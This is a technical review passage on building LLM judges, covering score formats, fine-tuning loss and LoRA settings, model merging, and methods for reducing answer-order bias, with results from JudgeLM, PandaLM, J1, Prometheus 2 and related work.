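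Whitehouse and colleagues call the variants comparable. That seems right for PaV and PaS, but PaVS scored lowest on five of the six tests. Its largest deficit, on FollowBenchEval, is only about 15 of 205 pairs, so it may be partly chance. Still, there is no sign that writing scores before the verdict helps. The reward in PaVS doesn't depend on the scores, so a judge that scores the answers 6 and 8 and then names the first as the winner gets the full reward if the first is better. A developer who wants to use the scores should therefore reward them, as PaS does.

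Whitehouse and colleagues favor having the judge give scores because scores show how strong a preference is and can be used to rank more than two answers. But a pairwise judge's scores are not grades on a fixed scale. In their comparison, the pairwise judge's scores clustered around a few values, and the gap between the better and the worse answer was larger than with a pointwise judge trained on the same pairs. They attribute this to training, in which the pairwise judge sees both answers at once and learns to separate them.

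### Turning two scores into a probability

The verdict rule treats "8 7" and "10 1" alike. JudgeArena keeps the difference. Its default prompt has the judge score each answer from 0 to 10, much as JudgeLM does, and the program converts the scores s_A and s_B into the probability that answer B is better:

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s_B − s_A))), with β = 0.3.

The constant β, the sharpness, sets how fast the probability moves away from one half as the scores diverge. Suppose A gets 8 and B gets 6. Then s_B − s_A = −2, the exponent is 0.6, and P(B wins) = 1/(1 + 1.82) = 0.35, so A wins with a probability of 65%. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 57%, and even 10 against 0 gives only 95%. Only the difference counts, so 4 against 2 gives the same probabilities as 10 against 8.

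Lushtaku and colleagues tested the conversion by estimating Elo ratings, which measure models' strength. The gap between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The researchers took 2,000 comparisons from a public site where people vote on pairs of answers, replaced the votes with a judge's scores and computed ratings for 20 models. These ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average, and a model rated 54 points above another wins about 58% of the time. The error was larger when they turned the same judge's scores into plain wins and losses.

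They attribute the improvement to the judge's confidence. Part of it could be an effect of scale, because keeping probabilities between 5% and 95% pulls the ratings closer together. Testing several values of β would help distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of two scores goes back to the study by Salinas and colleagues, who searched for good judge settings systematically. Earlier benchmarks had changed the judge model, the prompt and the output format all at once, so nobody could tell which change had mattered. They compared five output formats:

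- a letter for the better answer;
- a graded verdict, such as "much better", "better" or "equal";
- a score from 0 to 10 for each answer, a format they credit to JudgeLM;
- a single number from 0 to 1 for the preference between the two;
- an average of scores on five criteria, such as clarity and conciseness.

The judge could also state its confidence, write its own answer or explain itself first, and its output could be JSON or plain text. These four binary choices and the five formats make 5 × 2⁴ = 80 prompts. With seven open models, four temperatures (the setting for randomness) and the choice between judging each pair in one order or both, the search covered 4,480 configurations.

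To save money, Salinas and colleagues tried every configuration on a ninth of the human-labelled pairs, the best third on a third of the pairs, and the best ninth on all of them. Each stage costs a ninth as much as testing every configuration on every pair, so the whole search costs a third as much. They saved more by measuring each judge's agreement with people on single pairs. This gives a clearer signal from the same number of judgments than a common older method, which has the judge rank many models and compares the ranking with a human one. With 6,500 judgments, agreement could separate judges of 32 and 72 billion parameters (48% and 50%), while the ranking measure could not. They estimate that the search cost about $2,000, compared with about $2 million by the older method.

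The two-score format seems to lower cost more than it improves accuracy. Lushtaku and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash with their two-score prompt and with the Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt, in which the judge writes its own answer and then picks one of five verdicts. Agreement with human votes was about the same (Cohen's kappa of 0.17 and 0.16), but a thousand judgments cost $0.47 with the first prompt and $1.14 with the second. GPT-5.4 nano reached 0.11 both with the two-score prompt and with AlpacaEval's, in which the judge answers with a single letter. These values are low partly because the votes are noisy. When the researchers relabelled 200 cases by hand, their own agreement with the votes was only 0.2.

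All of these were general models given a prompt. A judge fine-tuned on one output format is harder to switch to another, but its developer can make the same choice before training.

### Ties and scores that contradict verdicts

A JudgeLM-style output can't contain a verdict that contradicts its scores, because the program derives the verdict from them. Contradictions appear when a developer asks the same model for scores and comparisons separately. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had general models grade single answers from 1 to 5 and also compare the answers in pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the two methods conflicted on 23.3% of pairs.

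Besides reversals, these conflicts include pairs with equal scores where the comparison has a winner, and pairs with different scores where the comparison is a tie. On a five-point scale, many answers of different quality have to share a score, so part of the 23.3% is due more to the coarse scale than to inconsistency in the judge.

Their remedy uses the probability the judge gives each possible score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. It would print "4" for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang, Song and colleagues also had the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and converted the result back. The full method cut conflicts to 14.9% without any training. However, it depends on the judge spreading its probability over several scores, and *RRC* found that a pointwise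 judge's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1.

Ties also produce contradictions between comparisons. A judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* found that most inconsistencies among comparisons were of this kind, and that circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were less common. But a sensible judge could produce the inconsistency with ties. If three answers have true qualities of 5.8, 5.4 and 5.0, and the judge declares a tie whenever the gap is under 0.5, then the first two tie, the last two tie, and the first beats the third.

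Many ties come from the usual procedure of judging a pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* instead adds up each answer's probability of winning across the two orders and picks the answer with the higher total. Suppose the judge gives A a 60% chance of winning and B 30% in one order, and A 40% and B 55% in the other. The usual procedure records a tie, but *TrustJudge* picks A because its total is 1.00 and B's is 0.85. With this and a related method, the share of answer sets with an inconsistency fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. That drop alone doesn't prove better judgment, because a judge that rarely declares ties has fewer chances to contradict itself. Agreement with the human-checked verdicts also rose, by between 1.2 and 6.9 points depending on the model.

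Training can also reduce ties. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise J1 by scoring the two answers of a pair separately and rewarding the judge only if the better one got the higher score, so ties got no reward. On PPE's correctness pairs, ties fell from 25.1% with the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama to 9.4% after training. Averaging repeated scores for each answer breaks more ties. The 70-billion-parameter pointwise J1 was right on 57.8% of all PPE pairs with one score per answer and on 70.0% with the mean of 32, close to the pairwise J1's 70.4% with 32 votes.

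### One answer, or three and more

JudgeLM's template can also grade a single answer. The program puts the reference answer where Assistant 1's answer would go and the answer to be graded where Assistant 2's would go. It then starts the judge's output with "10", as if the judge had already given the reference full marks, and the judge generates the second score.

In Zhu and colleagues' example, the task is to name the audience for advice to take a break from work and enjoy a bowl of ice cream. The reference answer describes working people who might like a sweet treat. The graded answer, "adults who are currently in the workforce", gets a 7. The method measures distance from the reference, so an answer better than the reference can't score above it.

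For three answers, the template gains a third block and the judge outputs three scores on the first line, so one call to the model replaces three pairwise comparisons. Zhu and colleagues checked the results by having three models answer their validation questions and ranking the answers both ways with the 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM. The two rankings were identical in 93.5% of cases. Two answers changed places in 6.4%, and all three moved in 0.1%.

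The comparison shows that the judge agrees with itself, and no human ranked the answers. The three models (Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B) also differ a lot in strength, which probably makes many rankings easy.

The scores are less stable than the order. The answer about adults in the workforce, which got a 7 against the reference, also got a 7 when paired with an absurd answer about professional athletes. Its score fell to 5 when a third, more detailed answer was added to that pair. A developer can use such scores to rank answers within one prompt, but shouldn't compare them across prompts. Length also limits how many answers a prompt can include, since Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, including the question, the answers and the judgment.

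## Supervised fine-tuning: loss, settings and scale

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce finished judgments, such as "8 6" followed by an explanation. Let x be the judging prompt and s₁, …, s_T the tokens of the target judgment. The standard loss, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives it for one example, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log P_θ(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, x),

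where θ stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over the T target tokens. A target token to which the model gives a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Each training step nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples.

Wang and colleagues trained PandaLM with this loss and no separate classification head (an extra output layer that chooses among fixed labels), so the model generates its verdict as an ordinary token. Normally only the judgment counts toward the loss. Zangooei and colleagues, for example, mask the prompt, so the model reads the question and the answers but doesn't learn to write them. Without the mask, much of the training would teach the model to imitate the answers, including the bad ones.

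### How little of the loss falls on the scores

In a target with two score tokens and a 150-token explanation, the scores make up 2/152 of the loss, or 1.3%, even though they alone determine the verdict. This assumes that every token has the same weight and ignores the space and the line break.

The length is realistic, since a prompted judge in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) needed about 150 tokens for a score with an explanation and 10 for a score alone. Written evaluations in training data can be much longer, averaging 773 tokens across the 35,612 pairwise records in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026). At that length, a two-token verdict would get 0.3% of the weight in the loss.

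Scores are harder to predict than most words, so they make up a somewhat larger share of the loss than of the tokens. If the score tokens averaged a loss of 1.2 and the explanation tokens 0.5, the scores would account for 3.1% of the total. Most of the training would still teach the model to write like its teacher. The loss can therefore fall because the model imitates the prose better, even if its verdicts don't improve, so agreement on held-out pairs is a safer guide to when to stop training.

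The loss also does not account for what the numbers mean. If the target is "8 6", then "7 6" gives the same verdict and "8 9" reverses it, but the loss depends only on the probability of the exact target. Zangooei and colleagues list one judge, TRACT (2025), whose training adds a loss that treats scores as numbers.

There are several ways to give the verdict more weight. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes one for a safety classifier that reasons before it labels. The method averages the loss separately within the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the formatting, then combines the averages, so a part doesn't count for less just because it is short. If the scores and explanation had equal weights, the two score tokens in the illustration would carry half the loss. *MENLO* (2025) goes further and trains on the grades alone, so its judge gives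 no reasons.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a family of judges called FARE on a mix of verdicts with explanations and verdicts alone. It deletes the explanation from a fixed share of the examples and changes their prompts to ask for only a verdict. Each judge can then explain its verdict or skip the explanation to answer faster.

JudgeLM did well with the ordinary loss, so a small share is not fatal. Its 100,000 training examples still contain 200,000 scores.

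### Training settings

The learning rate sets the size of each step, the batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and an epoch is one pass through the data. JudgeLM and PandaLM used nearly the same values. The third column gives the 2026 recipe that Zangooei and colleagues used to train six pointwise judges, one per criterion.

| | PandaLM-7B | JudgeLM | Six-criteria judges |
|---|---|---|---|
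| Base model | LLaMA | Vicuna, 7B, 13B and 33B | Qwen3-8B |
| Weights trained | all | all | LoRA add-on |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 16 |
| Epochs | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Longest text, in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Training examples | 300,000 | 100,000 | 1,538 to 2,684 per criterion |
| Steps, calculated | about 4,700 | about 2,300 | about 380 to 670 |

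The 2026 recipe uses a much higher learning rate because it trains with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. With this recipe's r = 32, LoRA trains 262,144, or 1.6% as many. This saves memory and lets a developer keep one base model and swap in a different add-on for each criterion.

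LoRA may reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter PandaLM with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then tested both versions on their human-labelled pairs. The fully trained version reached 66.9%, slightly above GPT-4's 66.5%, and the LoRA version reached 61.9%. That is less than three points above the 59.3% scored by the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model. This is a single comparison, and the result probably depends on the amount of data. LoRA's small set of added weights has less room to absorb PandaLM's 300,000 examples than the couple of thousand that Zangooei and colleagues used for each criterion.

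Computing time varies just as widely. *Flex-Judge* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that also handles images on about 1,000 examples, which took 1.5 hours on two A6000 graphics processors. Training Prometheus 2 in two model sizes on 300,000 examples took about 800 processor-hours on A100s.

### Larger models and more data

Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM at three model sizes and on four amounts of data, without their special techniques for answer order and references. The table shows agreement with GPT-4 on the validation pairs, without reference answers.

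| Model size | 3,500 examples | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.87% | 78.89% | 81.43% | 83.71% |
| 13B | 80.61% | 83.19% | 84.39% | 85.87% |
| 33B | 85.38% | 87.49% | 88.84% | 90.06% |

A larger model and more training data both help in every row and column, but model size helps more within this range. The 33B model trained on 3,500 examples beats the 7B model trained on 100,000. At the price Zhu and colleagues paid, the labels would cost about $140 for the 33B model and $4,000 for the 7B model. However, the 33B model costs more to run. It took 15 minutes to judge the 5,000 validation pairs, compared with 3 minutes for the 7B model.

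More data reduces disagreements steadily but slowly. At 7B, each roughly threefold increase in data removed about an eighth of the remaining disagreements. If that rate held, halving them would take several hundred times as much data. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since three epochs take about 80 steps with 3,500 examples and about 2,300 steps with 100,000.

A judge scored on agreement with GPT-4 gets credit for copying GPT-4's mistakes, so it is important to compare its judgments with people's too. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, the finished JudgeLM models agreed with people in 65.1% of cases at 7B, 69.0% at 13B and 75.2% at 33B. At least for these models, then, larger models do judge better.

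For FARE, Xu and colleagues gathered far more data: 2.5 million examples of five judging tasks, a third of them pairwise. As in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the current model judges each example several times (four in FARE), and fine-tuning uses one of the judgments that reached the correct verdict, if any did. But FARE's training continues from the latest weights each round instead of restarting.

| | JudgeBench | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench | When2Call |
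|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B start | 48.3% | 60.5% | 78.1% | 59.7% |
| FARE-8B | 55.7% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B start | 59.4% | 71.7% | 89.9% | 61.3% |
| FARE-20B | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.5% | 76.7% |

Training helped most on When2Call, which tests judgments about when an AI agent should use a tool. On the other three benchmarks, it added between 0.6 and 7.4 points. FARE-20B beat the 70-billion-parameter J1 on JudgeBench (64.3% against 60.0%), but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B had almost matched J1 before this training. FARE-8B started from an early version of Qwen3-8B that Xu and colleagues had given only brief preparatory training. The ordinary Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions and reason, slightly beat FARE-8B on PPE and RM-Bench. Even millions of examples may do little to improve a strong base model's judgment.

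With only a few hundred labels, fine-tuning may be the wrong method. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had judges compare answers on many attributes, then used human or other reference labels only to fit each attribute's weight. With 256 labels per data source, this reweighting was more accurate than LoRA fine-tuning for all four judges tested. For three of them, reweighting with 32 labels was more accurate than fine-tuning with 256. One likely reason is that a label indicates which answer should win, but not which attribute the model overrated.

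### Base model, data or method

JudgeLM differed from PandaLM in its base model, data and training techniques, so the gap between their headline scores doesn't show which change mattered. Zhu and colleagues' other experiments let us separate the effects of these changes. The figures below are for 7B models judging without references, and the first row compares results from two separate experiments.

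| Change | Setting | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Vicuna | 3,500 examples, plain | 71.3% to 75.9% | 69.6% to 73.5% |
| Vicuna to LLaMA2-chat | finished JudgeLM | 81.1% to 83.9% | 83.6% to 85.2% |
| PandaLM's 300,000 examples to 3,500 of JudgeLM's | LLaMA, plain | 68.6% to 71.3% | 74.8% to 69.6% |
| 3,500 to 100,000 examples | Vicuna, plain | 75.9% to 83.7% | 73.5% to 82.6% |
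| Adding all JudgeLM techniques | LLaMA, 3,500 examples | 71.3% to 75.0% | 69.6% to 76.3% |

The amount of data made the largest difference, though the changes compared in the table are of very different sizes. Replacing LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on chatbot conversations, raised agreement more than the three JudgeLM techniques combined (swap augmentation, training with references and reference drop). Those techniques raised consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped, more than they raised agreement.

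A developer today could get the gain from a better base model just by starting from a newer one. But the gains in the table can't simply be added together, because Zhu and colleagues measured them from different starting points. The effect of the techniques even changes sign as the amount of data grows.

### Agreement against consistency

The full set of techniques raised agreement with GPT-4 by 3.7 points when models were trained on 3,500 examples. With 100,000 examples, models trained without the techniques agreed with GPT-4 more than models trained with them, when neither was given a reference.

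| Model size | Agreement, plain | Agreement, full method | Consistency, plain | Consistency, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.71% | 81.11% | 82.62% | 83.57% |
| 13B | 85.87% | 84.33% | 83.01% | 85.01% |
| 33B | 90.06% | 89.03% | 87.93% | 91.36% |

With the full method, the larger model loses less agreement and gains more consistency. At 7B, the method lowers agreement by 2.6 points and raises consistency by less than one point, while at 33B it lowers agreement by one point and raises consistency by 3.4.

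Agreement with GPT-4 and consistency inevitably conflict to some extent, because GPT-4 itself kept its verdict in only 85.82% of cases when the answers were swapped. A perfect copy of GPT-4 would have the same consistency. A perfectly consistent judge could match GPT-4 in at most one of the two orders on the remaining 14.18% of pairs, so its agreement, averaged over both orders, could not exceed 92.9%. A judge that already imitates its teacher closely may therefore become more consistent by departing from the teacher's errors.

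The gap may also arise because the full-method models learn to judge both with and without references, and dividing training between two tasks may be harder for smaller models. The size of the drop in agreement at 7B fits this explanation. A test against human labels could show whether the plain models' extra agreement with GPT-4 reflects better judgment or closer copying of its quirks, but the published human comparisons cover only the finished models. For comparing chatbots, the 33B model trained with the full method looks like the better choice, since losing one point of agreement with an inconsistent teacher matters little, though the case for the full method is weaker at 7B.

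### Training two judges and merging them

JudgeLM learned only from comparisons. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, wanted one judge that could both compare two answers and grade a single answer from 1 to 5. Training one model on a mixture of both tasks, called joint training, is the obvious way. They instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on 100,000 grading examples and the other on 200,000 comparisons, and combined the weights:

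θ = α θ_point + (1 − α) θ_pair.

With α = 0.5, every weight in the merged model is the average of the two corresponding weights. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either parent. For the final models, Kim and colleagues used a variant called DARE-linear, which first drops a random part of each parent's changes from the base model and scales up the rest. The six merging methods they tried on the smaller model performed similarly on comparisons, averaging between 77.4% and 78.9%.

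The table compares the approaches. "Grading" is the correlation with GPT-4's grades, and "comparing" is the average accuracy on three collections of human-labelled pairs.

| Training | Grading, Mistral-7B | Comparing, Mistral-7B | Grading, Mixtral-8x7B | Comparing, Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

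Merging clearly helped grading. For comparing, it beat joint training by 3.9 points with the larger model but by only 0.4 with the smaller one, where it scored higher on one collection (70.8% against 65.5%) and lower on another (74.7% against 80.1%). Averaging alone doesn't explain the benefit, because accuracy fell slightly, from 72.6% to 72.2%, when Kim and colleagues merged two comparison models that differed only in their random seeds.

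Later work does not support merging as a general rule. In October 2026, Zangooei and colleagues compared it with joint training on their six criteria, and joint training did better on every criterion at every merging weight they tried. Joint training averaged 90.4 macro-F1. The best merges averaged 86.6, below the 87.9 of a model trained on grading alone.

Their explanation is that merging moves every weight by the same fraction, whether or not the weight matters to a task. Suppose one weight's best value is 0 for grading and 1 for comparing, and the grading loss rises nine times as steeply as the comparing loss. An equal merge puts the weight at 0.5. Joint training, which minimises the sum of the two losses, puts it at 0.1. The extra grading loss grows with the square of the weight's distance from 0, so it is 25 times smaller after joint training.

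By the same analysis, merging should do better when the two training sets are unrelated, because the two models then make partly independent errors and averaging cancels some of them. Zangooei and colleagues place Prometheus 2 in this category, but that seems inconsistent with how Kim and colleagues built their data. They made the comparisons by pairing answers from the grading set, so both sets share the same 20,000 instructions, criteria and reference answers. It remains unclear why merging worked so well for Prometheus 2.

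*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) also found that joint training worked far better than several merging methods, but its model outputs decisions directly and does not judge answers. Zangooei and colleagues tested their judges only on single answers. Neither result therefore overturns the 3.9-point gain on comparisons with Mixtral. Still, joint training has become the more common choice for judges that handle several tasks, including SFR-Judge, FARE and the multitask version of J1.

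## Making the verdict independent of answer order

A pairwise judge should prefer the same answer whichever one comes first. The version of JudgeLM that scored the two flower lists failed this test, giving 8 to whichever list came first and 6 to the other. When the categorised list came first, the judge praised it for sorting the flowers into shrubs, annuals and perennials. When the bare list came first, the judge praised it for correctly categorising the flowers as lilac, daisy, marigold and chrysanthemum, and objected that horticulture does not commonly use the other answer's categories. In both cases, the judge wrote the scores first and then justified them in its explanation.

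### Measuring the effect of order

To measure position bias, a developer runs the judge on every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. Zhu and colleagues classify the possible outcomes for answers A and B like this:

| | B first: A wins | B first: tie | B first: B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A first: A wins** | consistent | toward first | toward first |
| **A first: tie** | toward second | consistent | toward first |
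| **A first: B wins** | toward second | toward second | consistent |

Each pair is counted as consistent, biased toward the first answer or biased toward the second, so the three percentages add up to 100%. For the plain 7B JudgeLM trained on 3,500 examples, they were 73.45%, 19.83% and 6.72%. The judge changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the pairs when the answers were swapped, and about three in four of those changes favoured the first answer. Zhu and colleagues call the difference between the two biases, here 13.11 points, the delta bias.

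A judge with a low delta bias can still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4's delta bias was 2.00 points and the finished 33B JudgeLM's was 2.46, yet GPT-4 changed its verdict on 14% of pairs and JudgeLM on 9%. The 7B model probably did not learn its preference for the first answer from its teacher, GPT-4, which leaned slightly toward the second.

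A judge that always declares a tie is perfectly consistent, so high consistency doesn't show that a judge is good. Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Both would score about 50% if each pair appeared only once, in a random order.

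### Judging every pair twice

The simplest remedy, which needs no training, is to run the judge on both answer orders and record a tie whenever the verdicts conflict, as Wang and colleagues did with PandaLM. This doubles the computation needed for judging. It also gives the same label to pairs that the judge finds equal and pairs on which it contradicts itself, so a judge that always picked the first answer would seem to find every pair equal.

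The published counts suggest that this matters. On PandaLM's 999 test pairs, people declared 105 ties, PandaLM-7B 297, GPT-3.5 318 and GPT-4 330. So at least 225 of GPT-4's ties were on pairs where people picked a winner. GPT-4 disagreed with people on about 335 pairs, so these ties made up at least two thirds of its disagreements. Its 66.5% agreement with people therefore seems less bad, because it seldom picked the wrong winner. But the counts don't show how many of the 330 ties were contradictions.

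Zhu and colleagues call judging twice a compromise that leaves the judge as unreliable as before. For ranking, it may still be good enough. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts by how easy they are to understand, and student essays by quality. They ran every pair in both orders and compared the resulting rankings with human ratings. These are some of the results for the school texts:

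| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B picked the first text in both orders on 78% of the pairs, yet it still ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Contradictions are most common when two texts are close in quality, and mistakes on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. Across both collections, consistency on the pairs furthest apart in quality predicted ranking quality well, while overall consistency was not a statistically significant predictor. These results are less reassuring for a developer comparing two similar versions of a model, since many of those pairs will be close.

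A simple model explains why close pairs flip. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, let θ stand for how strongly the judge prefers answer A for its content and β for its preference for the first position. The log-odds that it picks A over B are then

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when B comes first.

Separating θ from β requires the log-odds from both orders. θ is a quarter of their sum, and β is a quarter of their difference. Suppose the judge picks A with a probability of 80% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so θ is 0.25 and β is 0.45. Without the position effect, A would win with a probability of 62%, but PandaLM's rule records a tie. In this model, the favoured answer changes with the order whenever β is larger than θ in absolute value, which happens only when content has little effect on the judge's choice.

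The model uses one fixed β for each judge, which seems too simple. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the school texts but only 3% on the essays. A correction estimated on one kind of material could make the bias worse on another.

### Swapping the training examples

Swap augmentation tackles the problem during training. For each training example, a program exchanges the two answers, their scores and the references to them in the explanation, so a target of "8 6" becomes "6 8". This requires no new labels, and the finished judge needs only one run per pair. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the 7B model with 3,500 examples:

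| | Baseline | With swap augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.87% | 76.51% |
| Consistency | 73.45% | 78.89% |
| Bias toward first | 19.83% | 15.34% |
| Bias toward second | 6.72% | 5.77% |
| Delta bias | 13.11 | 9.57 |

Most of the gain in consistency came from a smaller bias toward the first answer, but the judge still changed its verdict on a fifth of the pairs. The effect was similar with LLaMA as the base model, where consistency rose from 69.6% to 73.5% and agreement from 71.3% to 72.4%.

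On the flower question, the judge trained with swap augmentation gave the categorised list 8 and the bare list 2 in both orders. Its explanation was less reliable. When the bare list came first, the explanation began by calling Assistant 1's response, the bare list, more helpful, even though the judge gave Assistant 2 the 8.

Collecting more examples is an alternative to swapping. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping gave almost the same consistency (78.3%) but higher agreement (78.9%). Swapping therefore seems to be an easy way to gain consistency, while new examples also teach the model to judge better. Part of the benefit of swapping may come from longer training, since the swapped copies add examples.

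A large enough model trained on enough data loses much of its bias toward one position, even without swap augmentation. In the plain JudgeLM models, bias toward the first answer fell from 19.8% in the smallest to 6.9% in the largest, while bias toward the second stayed between 4.5% and 6.7% in every model. The verdicts that still change with answer order favor each position about equally, and may mostly involve pairs too close in quality for the model to separate reliably. Xu and colleagues also saw consistency rise steadily as they trained FARE on more examples, with the largest gains in an earlier run that started from a weaker model.

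### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

Swap augmentation presents the two orders to the model as unrelated examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If each correct verdict earns 1, a judge that always picks the first answer earns 0.5 on average, the same as guessing at random.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested a stricter reward for J1, putting both orders of a pair in the same training batch and giving a reward of 1 only if the judge was right in both. A judge that always picks the first answer then gets 0, and one that guesses at random averages 0.25. They compared this with training on one random order per pair and with training on both orders under the ordinary reward. They also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. The table shows results for the 8B models. "Undecided" means that a pairwise judge changed its verdict when the order changed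 or a pointwise judge gave both answers the same score.

| Training | JudgeBench, position-consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, undecided | PPE correctness, position-consistent accuracy | PPE correctness, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained Llama | 32.3% | 37.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, one order | 36.6% | 32.9% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Pairwise, both orders | 42.0% | 27.7% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
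| Pairwise, consistency reward | 45.4% | 26.0% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise | 57.7% | 8.0% | 53.8% | 9.4% |

On JudgeBench, both steps seem to help the pairwise judge, but the benchmark has only 350 pairs, so the gains amount to about 19 and 12 pairs. PPE's correctness part has 12,700 pairs, so its results are more reliable. There, adding the second order made little difference, while the consistency reward raised position-consistent accuracy by 4.8 points.

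However, the consistency reward did not produce more correct verdicts. On the same PPE pairs, accuracy averaged over the two orders was 58.8% with the ordinary reward and 58.3% with the consistency reward. With the consistency reward, the judge was more often correct in both orders on the same pair.

*MJ1* (2026) adapts the idea for a judge that handles images as well as text. For each training case, the judge writes 32 judgments, and the method copies each one with the answers and all references to them swapped. Training then compares all 64 judgments with one another.

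### Grading each answer alone

A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so their order cannot affect its verdict. The 8B pointwise J1 beat the best pairwise version on JudgeBench by 12.3 points, but at 70B both kinds scored 60.0%.

The gap at 8B is partly due to the measure. When a pairwise judge can't tell two answers apart, its verdict often changes with the order, and it gets no credit. A pointwise judge in the same position may still give slightly different scores, more or less by chance, and about half of these guesses will be right. A fairer comparison gives half credit for each tie and averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders:

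| | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, JudgeBench | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| 8B, PPE correctness | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| 70B, PPE correctness | 72.6% | 71.9% |

The 8B pairwise figures use the consistency reward, and the 70B figures use both orders with the ordinary reward. Measured this way, the pointwise judge has at most a small advantage, and the pairwise judge is slightly ahead at 70B.

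Pointwise judges are consistent, but they produce ties. The 70B pointwise J1 gave equal scores on 16.6% of JudgeBench pairs, even though ties earned no reward during training. Ties can be far more common with general models. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and also compare them directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of the pairs were tied, compared with 3.9% in direct comparison. When one answer was better but the scores were equal, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not record.

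Pointwise judging can also have a position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies judges that choose a score from a list, where a score's place in the list may influence the choice. It proposes running the judge with several arrangements of the list, so that each score appears equally often in each place.

### Grouping the two orders in J4R

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links the two orders differently in reinforcement learning. It starts from GRPO, the algorithm that J1 also uses. In GRPO, the model writes a group of judgments for the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The size of the change depends on each judgment's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

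J4R treats the two orders as equivalent versions of one prompt. The judge writes 16 judgments for each order, and the advantage of a judgment with reward R is

(R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its 16) / (standard deviation of its 16).

Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, so all 16 of its judgments are right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO uses a separate group for each order, so the rewards within each group are equal and provide no training signal. When both orders are combined in one group, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Each correct judgment then gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, which trains the judge to stop always picking the first answer.

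Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of answers to logic and maths questions. They tested it on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs. They measured position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
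|---|---|---|---|---|
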